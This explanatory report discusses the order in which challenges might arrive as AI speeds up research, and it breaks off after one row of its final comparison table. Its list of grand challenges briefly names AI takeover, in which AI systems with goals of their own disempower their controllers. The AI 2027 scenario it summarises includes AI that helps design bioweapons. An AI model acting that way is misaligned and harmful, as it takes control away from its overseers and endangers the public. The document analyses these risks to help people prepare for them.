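# The likely order of societal challenges as AI speeds up research

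## What would arrive, and what counts as arriving?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that begins when AI systems do AI research themselves, so that years of advances take months or less. The idea goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. Some researchers expect it to lead to a technology explosion, in which science and engineering in general speed up, and an industrial explosion, in which robots and AI build more robots, factories and chips. If they are right, problems that people expect to face over a century, such as new weapons, new ways to seize power and claims on the resources of space, could arrive within a few years. Researchers disagree about which of these problems would come first.

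### Three linked explosions

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the intelligence explosion as a loop. AI systems that get better at AI research act as a larger and faster research staff. That staff produces better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. The group behind the paper includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips require factories that take years to build.

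Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, E for the amount of effective research labour, λ for how much extra labour adds, and β for how fast new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues write the growth of A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If λ and β equal the averages of their figures (1.40 and 1.01) and A first doubles in 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half.

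That number is more an illustration than a forecast. For one of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and the calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew very fast, which may have made research look more productive than it was. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even.

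Their own main claim is about the technology explosion. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models rises about 2.5-fold while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. This makes little difference while AI contributes a small part of total research effort, but once AI effort matches all human effort, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. In their model, a century of technological progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, it rises ten-million-fold.

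An obvious objection is that research also needs experiments, equipment and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and raise the required increase in research thinking to 10,000-fold, which their scenario still easily exceeds. They add that a century's worth of progress is a total over all fields, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly while drug trials remain slow. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that even AI that generally outperforms people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. The main question is how far thinking can replace experiments and other physical work. If it can't, even a thousandfold margin in thinking would speed up progress very little.

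The industrial explosion would require capable robots as well as AI. Machines have long increased what workers produce, but factories still need people, and the supply of people limits growth. If AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all skilled manual labour, robots and factories could build more robots, factories and power plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even months. They expect a slow start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. The extra chips and electricity from this growth would then speed up AI progress.

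To convey what a century in a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts some seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes of that time to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice, but people and institutions would not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, which is probably more accurate. In this version, technology changes as much as it really did over the century, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

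### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled significantly affects how well the future goes. They sort these challenges into ten groups.

| Grand challenge | What would arrive |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with goals of their own disempower the people who are supposed to control them |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, vastly larger nuclear arsenals, atomically precise manufacturing (building products by placing molecules exactly) |
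| Power-concentrating mechanisms | Automated armies and bureaucracies allow a ruler, a company or one person to govern without many supporters |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | Surveillance, permanently loyal AI and unbreakable commitments allow a regime to keep its values in force indefinitely |
| AI agents and digital minds | AI systems act in society in great numbers, and some of them may deserve moral consideration |
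| Space governance | States or companies claim resources in the Solar System and, later, other star systems |
| New competitive pressures | Races reward whoever cuts corners, and people hand more and more functions to AI in order to keep up |
| Epistemic disruption | AI persuasion, or a blanket distrust of it, damages the way people form beliefs |
| Abundance | Enormous wealth, which a few may keep or many may share |
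| Unknown unknowns | Technologies and ideas that nobody has thought of yet |

The entries are hard to put in order because they are of different kinds. A new weapon can have a date, while competitive pressure builds up gradually and makes several of the other problems worse. Cyber attacks and the loss of wage income are major concerns in 2026, but neither has its own heading. Cyber attacks come up under military coups, and the loss of wage income under economic concentration. Chan and colleagues name both cyber attacks and labour market disruption among the risks that an intelligence explosion would bring forward.

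### Four stages of arrival

Even a weapon can be said to arrive at several different points. Researchers may first show a capability in a laboratory. Later, many people may be able to get hold of it, and later still, people may use it at scale. At some point it may also force a decision that is hard to reverse, such as a treaty, a constitutional change or a war. A biologist who worries about misuse will watch for wide access, while an economist will wait for wide use to show up in the statistics, so they can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether something has arrived.

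The definition of arrival can change which challenge comes first. Suppose that an army demonstrates a swarm of self-guiding drones in 2028, but each drone costs so much that nobody deploys them in large numbers until 2035. In 2030, a company demonstrates a program for forging video evidence. Because it is only software, millions of people have it by the end of that year, and by 2031 courts everywhere are struggling with forged exhibits. Drones come first by two years if arrival means a laboratory demonstration, but forgery comes first by four if it means use at scale.

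The stages can also occur out of order, with an irreversible decision made well before the technology it concerns arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that governments are already settling norms for autonomous weapons, and they expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

One can order challenges by calendar date or relative to milestones in AI itself. Ordering by date requires a view on when AI will take over research, and forecasters differ on that by decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one milestone, the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers, as an agreed marker for the start of an intelligence explosion. A five-year delay in AI progress would push back most of the calendar dates but could leave the order relative to milestones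 unchanged.

The most important milestone is the arrival of AI that could help with the challenge in question. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, AI that can disrupt public reasoning might well arrive before AI that can keep the disruption in check. If so, people would have to cope largely without AI's help, whatever the year. Calendar time still matters because parliaments and treaty negotiations don't speed up with research. If research went ten times faster, two challenges that would have come five years apart would come six months apart.

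The order matters because people need to prepare now for challenges that will arrive before better tools can help, but can leave some later ones to those tools. It also matters because a badly handled early challenge can weaken the institutions that have to deal with the next one.

### AI research automation in late 2026

Everything so far depends on AI taking over AI research, which is well under way at the leading companies by late 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures. AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage at the start of 2025. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

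In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that scores on a composite of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

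The headline estimate of a doubled pace is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated, on average, that it made them around 12 times as productive. If that were close to right, one would expect the pace to have more than doubled, so either the employees overestimate their gains or something other than their own work limits the pace.

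OpenAI's figures show a similar but uneven rise. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026), citing a company report of 18 November, says the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that some of this may reflect a change in which tasks its researchers delegate. Working on their own, the agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for inference systems (the software that runs finished models).

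Ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the researchers responsible for its pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* of 30 November that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

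Chan and colleagues wrote in September that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though the gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. To cross that threshold, AI must be able to keep accelerating AI progress even if human staff and computing power stop growing. A doubled pace does not meet that condition by itself, and METR did not measure what would happen if the other inputs stopped growing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research literature, similarly finds that some systems have improved the way they produce later improvements, in limited settings, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

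Anthropic's policy sets a different threshold at "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer owes stronger safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the company has already crossed it. Her view is compatible with that of Chan and colleagues, since a dramatic speed-up can still depend on more people and more chips.

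In terms of the four stages, research automation is in use at scale inside a handful of companies, but its strongest versions are available to almost nobody else. The acceleration that METR measured came from unreleased models. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister in a letter that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments could learn of new abilities late. The leaders also wrote that automation could speed up AI progress markedly in 2027, but that they do not know when or by how much.

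## What makes one challenge arrive before another?

The acceleration inside AI companies would reach other fields at different speeds. Research that consists mostly of thinking can speed up as soon as AI thinks well enough, but research that depends on experiments, factories or permits is also limited by the time those take. Predicting which challenge comes first therefore requires knowing what each one depends on besides thinking.

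Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut, three researchers who study the transition to advanced AI, list five things to look at in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025):

- Technical requirements: which capabilities and breakthroughs a development needs, and whether a shorter path exists.
- Attention and investment: whether people are already working towards it or will have reason to, and whether they will meet social or political resistance.
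- Time to transformation: how long refinement, deployment and adoption take.
- Comparison: whether the existence of one technology makes it likely that another is already in use.
- Deliberate effort: whether funders, engineers or public debate push one technology ahead of others because of its expected effects.

They don't weight these factors or offer a formula. Other researchers have studied the technical requirements in more depth, especially how much extra thinking helps to meet them.

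### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He introduces it with the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and has a commercial interest in high estimates, but much of the essay is about what would hold AI back.

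He names five limits. Processes in the outside world take time, and a scientist's skill doesn't make cells divide faster. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Finally, the laws of physics restrict, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip.

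Most of these limits can loosen with time. Better AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or speed up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei expects these limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first and much less later. If he is right, the gap between fast and slow fields should be widest in the early years.

In biology, he estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of all progress. He thinks they depend more on talent than on resources, because the same few people keep making them and often could have made them much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often,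 but doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, since experiments take time and some have to follow one another. If each animal study takes two months and researchers need its result to design the next, they can complete only six a year, however good the designs are.

Some proposed ceilings are higher. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) includes a questionnaire on how plausible researchers find certain maximum speed-ups in their own projects. The proposed maximums are about 100-fold for designing experiments, about 25-fold for a physical task with the help of robots and automated laboratories, and 100-fold for ethics approval and permits, assuming institutions adapt. If institutions didn't adapt and an ethics committee still met once a month, a project could easily spend more time waiting for the committee than in the laboratory.

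### The research equation

MacAskill and Moorhouse express the role of thinking in an equation in the notes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*:

growth rate of A = α · (C^γ · P^(1−γ))^λ · A^(−β)

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for AI software, but A now stands for the level of technology in general. C is cognitive labour, the thinking that people and AI put into research. P stands for physical inputs such as manual work and laboratory equipment, and α is a constant. The exponent γ is the cognitive share, the weight of thinking in producing progress.

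The exponents λ and β mean the same as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. At that value, a hundredfold rise in research effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast. They set β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 2.4.

If P and A stay fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to C^(γλ), so making progress ten times as fast requires C to rise by a factor of 10^(1/(γλ)). That factor is about 22 if only thinking counts (γ = 1), about 80 if γ = 0.7, and about 28,000 if γ = 0.3. Extra physical inputs reduce these numbers, most of all where the cognitive share is low.

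| Cognitive share γ | Rise in C for a tenfold pace, P fixed | Rise in C for a tenfold pace, P also up tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22-fold | 22-fold |
| 0.7 | 80-fold | 30-fold |
| 0.3 | 28,000-fold | 130-fold |

MacAskill and Moorhouse take the value of 0.7 from American statistics, in which labour makes up about 70% of research spending. This is a rough stand-in, because a technician's wages count as labour even if the work is mostly manual, while AI might be able to do some of what laboratories now pay for under other headings. They apply 0.7 to research as a whole. The value of 0.3 is for an imaginary field that relies heavily on equipment, and does not come from them. The differences in γ between fields are therefore illustrative and have not been measured.

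Because ideas get harder to find, C has to keep growing to sustain the tenfold pace. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's method, with P still fixed, it would have to grow by about 57% a year if γ is 0.7 and about 133% a year if γ is 0.3. Over a decade, the total rise would be roughly 7,000-fold at 0.7 and more than a hundred-million-fold at 0.3. Their conservative scenario, in which AI research effort grows ten-million-fold, would easily be enough if γ is 0.7, but at 0.3 it would fall short unless laboratories and equipment grew too.

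### If thinking cannot replace experiments

The equation overstates what AI can do because it assumes that enough C can make up for any shortage of P, and nobody believes that this holds without limit. It implies, for example, that an astronomer with one old telescope and sufficient AI could match every observatory in the world.

At the other extreme, thinking and experiments are strict complements, like pilots and planes. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year and each needs a week of thought. The laboratory can then use only 100 weeks of thought a year, and 1,000 weeks would produce no more. In such a field, even a millionfold rise in AI research effort would change nothing until somebody built more laboratories.

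When extra thinking speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the overall gain. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times as fast. Speeding up 40% of the work 90-fold makes the whole only about 65% faster.

If thinking takes up a fraction f of the working time in a field, speeding it up with AI can't make the whole field more than 1/(1 − f) times faster. The ceiling is 3.3 if thinking takes up 70% of the time, and 1.4 if it takes up 30%. A tenfold pace would require AI to speed up more than 90% of the work. In the research equation, by contrast, an 80-fold rise in thinking is enough for a tenfold pace at γ = 0.7. Duraisamy calls the ceiling calculation simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks keep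 the same proportions.

There is little evidence on which picture is closer to the truth. In a first attempt for AI research, where experiments are computer runs, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, which is 1 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation and 0 for strict complements. When Whitfill and Wu assume that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, their estimate is near zero, which means extra thinking alone might not produce explosive progress. If researchers can learn what they need from small runs and extrapolate, computing power matters much less.

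Chan and colleagues consider the question open. They add that, in this analysis, more efficient algorithms alone would not remove the bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. So even a field that doesn't need physical laboratories or factories may have a physical limit.

The equation also doesn't distinguish the amount of thinking from its quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper. The paper therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If a system can't pick promising research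 questions, running a million copies of it may only produce more work on poor ones.

Researchers also can't always work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as a separate limit that conventional models leave out. MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version of it in which each doubling of the research force adds only a fixed amount to the pace of progress. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort would then raise productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is still 13 times as fast, but the calculation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on these assumptions.

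Those who expect fast progress reply that AI could get far more out of existing laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most useful ones and analysing the results. Simulations could replace other experiments. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which laboratories would otherwise have to work out one at a time.

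AI could also direct people, which Amodei compares to a professor telling graduate students which experiments to run. Money might also help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better AI raises economic output, which can pay for more computing power and data.

These are good replies, but each has limits. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades collecting, so simulation may work best where plenty of data already exists. Even a perfectly chosen experiment on cells takes as long as the cells take to grow. And it may be hard to direct people in work that depends on skills they can't put into words. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of AI assistance for scientists' physical work, found that such tasks are currently hard to automate. The scientists in the study most valued systems that helped with memory, attention and record-keeping, and wanted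 them to stay in the background unless an error became critical.

AI can probably loosen the limit on experiments in every field, but much faster in some than in others. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) sets out what one would need to measure in each field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Good figures for these would be much better than guessing at γ.

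### Answers that a computer can check

Someone also has to check which of AI's answers are right. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) lists physical evidence, validation, trust and institutional authority among the things that would limit science if reasoning, coding and analysis became abundant. It treats fields where all the research can be done on a computer as a separate case.

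In some of those fields, checking takes almost no effort because a computer can verify a formal proof, or run a program against a set of tests, without human help. This speeds up research directly and also makes AI better at those fields. Chan and colleagues explain that AI has relied heavily on text from the internet, and that the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have found another source of training data by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their attempts succeed.

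AI research shares this advantage, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and test whether the resulting model is better. In biology, feedback may be slow, expensive and ambiguous. It might take weeks to find out that a result was probably a measurement error. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as cyber operations and mathematics long before it does in general. The difference in feedback would help explain such a gap.

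Automatic checks only cover what someone has managed to specify. A program can pass all its tests and still be very hard to maintain. Persuasion is only partly easy to check. A company can measure within minutes whether a message has changed what readers say they believe, but it can't so easily find out whether they will vote differently next year. AI will probably improve first at tasks that give a quick score, which may not be the tasks that matter most for society.

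### Incentives, factories, adoption and law

AI companies also have unusually strong reasons to automate their own research. Chan and colleagues note that success would give them a major competitive edge, and that they know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Incentives like these can change the order we would expect from technical difficulty alone. A government that fears a rival's weapon may pay for ten expensive prototypes at once, while a technically easier project waits because it has no paying customer.

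How quickly a working technology spreads depends on whether it is software or a physical product. A company can copy a finished program at almost no cost, but building a machine from a finished design takes materials, suppliers and a factory. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in ten months. If the first version of the machine works poorly, the builders may also have to redo part of the factory.

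Adoption can add years, but people often misjudge how many. The notes to Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the same article, quote an optimistic 1991 case for hypertext. Its author thought hypertext could be very useful to a small community but would struggle to reach as many readers as serious books have. The World Wide Web, which consists of hypertext, now reaches billions of people.

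Forethought gives several reasons why adoption can be quick. Companies can add a new tool to a product that people already use, as email providers did with spam filters. Some technologies also matter without many users. A few journalists could consult an automated forecaster on behalf of all their readers, and a single person could use some weapons to kill thousands of people.

Laws can hold back technology that already works. Amodei says, for example, that regulation or misplaced fears have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight. Others would say some of those fears were reasonable, but either way the delay had little to do with a lack of ideas.

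Procedures slow things down even when people are in a hurry. American regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in about nine months, far faster than usual, but almost a month passed between the announcement of trial results for Pfizer's vaccine and a key meeting about its approval. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect one reason was a rule requiring regulators to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

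They also doubt that slow permits could hold back industry for long during explosive growth. A country that refused to build would fall far behind economically and militarily, and if one country waived its permit rules and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. This argument is stronger for goods that give a country power over others than for, say, a cancer drug, since a government that insists on long drug trials doesn't lose a war as a result.

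### Technologies that wait for other technologies

When one technology requires another, their order is fixed even if nobody can predict the dates. A factory in which robots build more robots can't come before capable robots. Robots need AI that can control their movements in unfamiliar surroundings, so a world with robots that can do most manual jobs almost certainly has very capable AI too. Forethought uses the term "comparison" for this kind of inference.

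Many dependencies are looser. Biologists can do experiments without robots, but good robots would let them do many more. A field can therefore start slowly and speed up sharply when a tool from another field arrives. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Engineering work is probably harder to do in parallel, because an engineer usually has to build and test one version before knowing what is wrong with it, and each part of a machine has to work with the others. Complicated machines may therefore take longer to arrive.

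### What order the factors predict

Together, these factors suggest that digital challenges will arrive first. A large share of the work behind cyber attacks, forged evidence, AI persuasion and automated AI research is cognitive. The experiments are mostly quick and cheap, and a computer can usually check at least part of the result. These challenges also require no factories beyond those that already make computers, and the finished products spread by copying.

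Biological challenges should come next. AI can do much of the design on a computer, but the designs still need testing in living things, which takes days in cells and years in people. But the work needs only modest equipment compared with what heavy industry needs, and a single laboratory can be enough.

Robots in large numbers, atomically precise manufacturing and industry in space should come last, because they need many successive prototypes, special materials and a lot of construction. Some of them also depend on others in the group.

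This ranking is a tendency, and it does little to predict when challenges that depend on political decisions will arrive. A government can sign a space treaty or grant legal rights to AI systems at any time. Incentives and laws can also move a technology up or down the list. An army might pay for drone swarms years before cheap household robots exist, even though both need factories. Licensing rules could keep AI out of medical practice long after it outperforms doctors at diagnosis, which mostly requires thinking.

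People who intend harm can also skip many of the delays that hold up everyone else, because they don't apply for permits or wait for trials. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time. The threat could therefore arrive well before the protection, even if AI helped equally with the research behind each.

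## Which sequences have been proposed, and where do they disagree?

Hardly anyone has set out to predict the order of these challenges. Forethought observed in December 2025 that researchers had given this question much less explicit attention than the question of when advanced AI will arrive. Most existing answers come from work with another purpose, such as advice on what to prepare for, a scenario that assigns dates to AI developments, or a survey about jobs. They disagree partly because they don't all date the same thing.

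### Reasoning and power first, nanotechnology last

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* orders challenges by whether people can leave them to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should prepare now for a challenge if it will arrive before superintelligence can help, or if the best opportunities to deal with it will have passed by then.

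Their early challenges include damage to public reasoning and a seizure of power, in which people use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. They expect the risk of such a seizure to come before the risk of AI takeover. A seizure would also be hard to undo, because whoever had seized power would control the superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the balance. They add that AI takeover and highly destructive technologies could also come too early for superintelligence to help.

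MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology and preference-shaping to come late. Preference-shaping means using neuroscience, psychology or brain-computer interfaces to change what people want. A religious believer, for example, might use it to make himself or his children almost incapable of losing their faith. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for either technology now. They argue that if AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in both technologies, because these could affect other challenges.

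This order is coarse, because their category of highly destructive technologies includes both engineered pathogens, which could come early, and atomically precise manufacturing, which they expect late. They say little about why the latter should be late, although its need for many successive prototypes is a good reason. Space governance and digital minds are hard to place, because the technology may be years away while the best chance to agree on rules may be now.

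### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed sequence, with dates that make the order clear. It tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. The scenario draws on extrapolated trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

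| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Hack well, and give substantial help to someone designing a biological weapon |
| Early 2026 | Make algorithmic research 50% faster, and match top professional teams on hacking tasks that take them four hours |
| Late 2026 | Do everything that a computer science degree teaches, which throws the market for junior programmers into turmoil |
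| February 2027 | Hack almost as well as the best humans, in thousands of copies at once |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human programmers |
| August 2027 | Outperform the best human AI researchers |
| December 2027 | Greatly outperform the best humans at every cognitive task |

In AI 2027, coding and AI research advance first because OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, focuses on them, has plenty of its own code to train on, and can easily generate automatic feedback. The ability to hack is a by-product of the same training.

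Help with biological weapons comes as early as hacking, which is more surprising because biological experiments are slow. It can come this early because it consists of existing knowledge the AI has absorbed from many fields, not new discoveries. This help doesn't automatically become widely available. In July 2027, outside testers conclude that a modified version of a cheap public model would be extremely dangerous in the hands of amateurs, but the ordinary version runs on OpenBrain's servers and its safeguards hold.

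Political persuasion comes comparatively late. In August 2027, when one in ten Americans already considers an AI a close friend, American officials are still asking what would happen if AI could run better propaganda campaigns than an intelligence agency. Robots play no part in the story up to September 2027, when AI has already overtaken every human AI researcher.

The dates in *AI 2027* were less firm than its title suggests. Eli Lifland and his four co-authors later explained that 2027 had been the most likely single year in their forecasts, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030. In July 2025 they updated their forecast, which pushed the median back by a year and a half.

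AI 2027 is also very uncertain about the speed of the last steps. In its story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything over the course of 2027. It considers a pace up to five times faster or slower plausible, so this might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

So far, the real pace of AI research looks fairly close to the scenario. Around the start of 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's older model can double the pace of algorithmic progress and its newest can triple it. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was nearly double the earlier pace. That might be ahead of the scenario, because METR estimated the pace of AI progress as a whole. In the scenario, better algorithms account for only about half of progress, so doubling their pace would speed up the total by about 50%.

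But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and even if the forecast of OpenBrain's overall speed is exactly right, AI could still develop skills in hacking, persuasion and biology in a different order.

### Research first or the economy first?

Forethought doesn't commit itself to one order but describes three possible paths:

- Silent intelligence explosion: AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives in a world much like today's, whose institutions have had little practice with advanced AI.
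- Turbocharged economy: AI takes on larger and larger tasks in many industries, and people learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability. Some people become extremely rich while many others lose their jobs. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people. An intelligence explosion begins in earnest only later.
- Epistemics first: AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works in the background of platforms that people already use, and increasingly determines what they see and trust. More independent AI systems later become part of the same infrastructure.

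The researchers who proposed these paths suspect that AI will change how people reason and make decisions before anything like superintelligence exists. They are more confident that the order matters than that they have the order right.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research institute Epoch AI take a firmer position. According to Forethought, their article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues for roughly the order of the turbocharged economy. One reason to expect this order is that research employs only a small share of workers, so automating everything else is worth far more. Another is that a researcher's job involves planning, handling equipment, convincing colleagues and more, so an AI that could do all of it could probably do most other jobs too.

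This argument is strong for laboratory science but weaker for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. They cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028, AI could complete AI research projects that take people months. Both sides could be right if AI first takes over AI research inside a few companies, then much of the economy's ordinary office work, and only after that the research that needs laboratories.

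Broad automation also doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So companies could keep automating more work with existing AI abilities even if the best models stopped improving.

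This would take years, however. If the software loop accelerates as much as some estimates suggest, it could finish while most companies are still waiting for prices to fall. If it slows down instead, something like the turbocharged economy becomes much more likely. The order therefore depends a lot on r, which measures whether returns to AI research are high enough for progress to accelerate.

*AI 2027* is somewhere in between. In the story, AI affects the stock and job markets before research takes off, and 10,000 people protest against it in Washington in late 2026. But OpenBrain keeps its strongest models to itself, so most of the public doesn't see the intelligence explosion begin.

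### What AI researchers predicted

The oldest of these orders comes from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and her colleagues. They asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various activities. The combined forecasts, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, gave AI even odds of outperforming people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031, writing a bestseller by 2049 and working as a surgeon by 2053. The respondents expected mathematical research to take decades longer than truck driving, and their own job to take even longer.

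AI seems to be taking on at least two of these activities, AI research and mathematics, out of order. AI research is the clearest case, because AI already completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work largely on its own, while people still staff nearly all shops. In mathematics, Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI's AI generated in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check.

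AI hasn't fully taken over shop work or research, so the survey could still be right that it will master shop work first. But it has clearly got further with mathematics and AI research. The respondents may have ranked activities by how hard people find them. Most people find stacking shelves far easier than research mathematics, but a computer can practise proofs much more easily than it can practise stacking shelves.

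The answers also depended on how Grace and her colleagues worded the question. Respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, but when asked about all jobs, they put it at about 120 years. Since two versions of almost the same question produced answers 75 years apart, the four-year gap between the forecasts for trucks and shops means very little.

### Where the proposals differ

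| Proposal | First | Middle | Last | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Damage to public reasoning, human power grabs | AI takeover | Nanotechnology, preference-shaping | The early challenges need only AI of intermediate ability |
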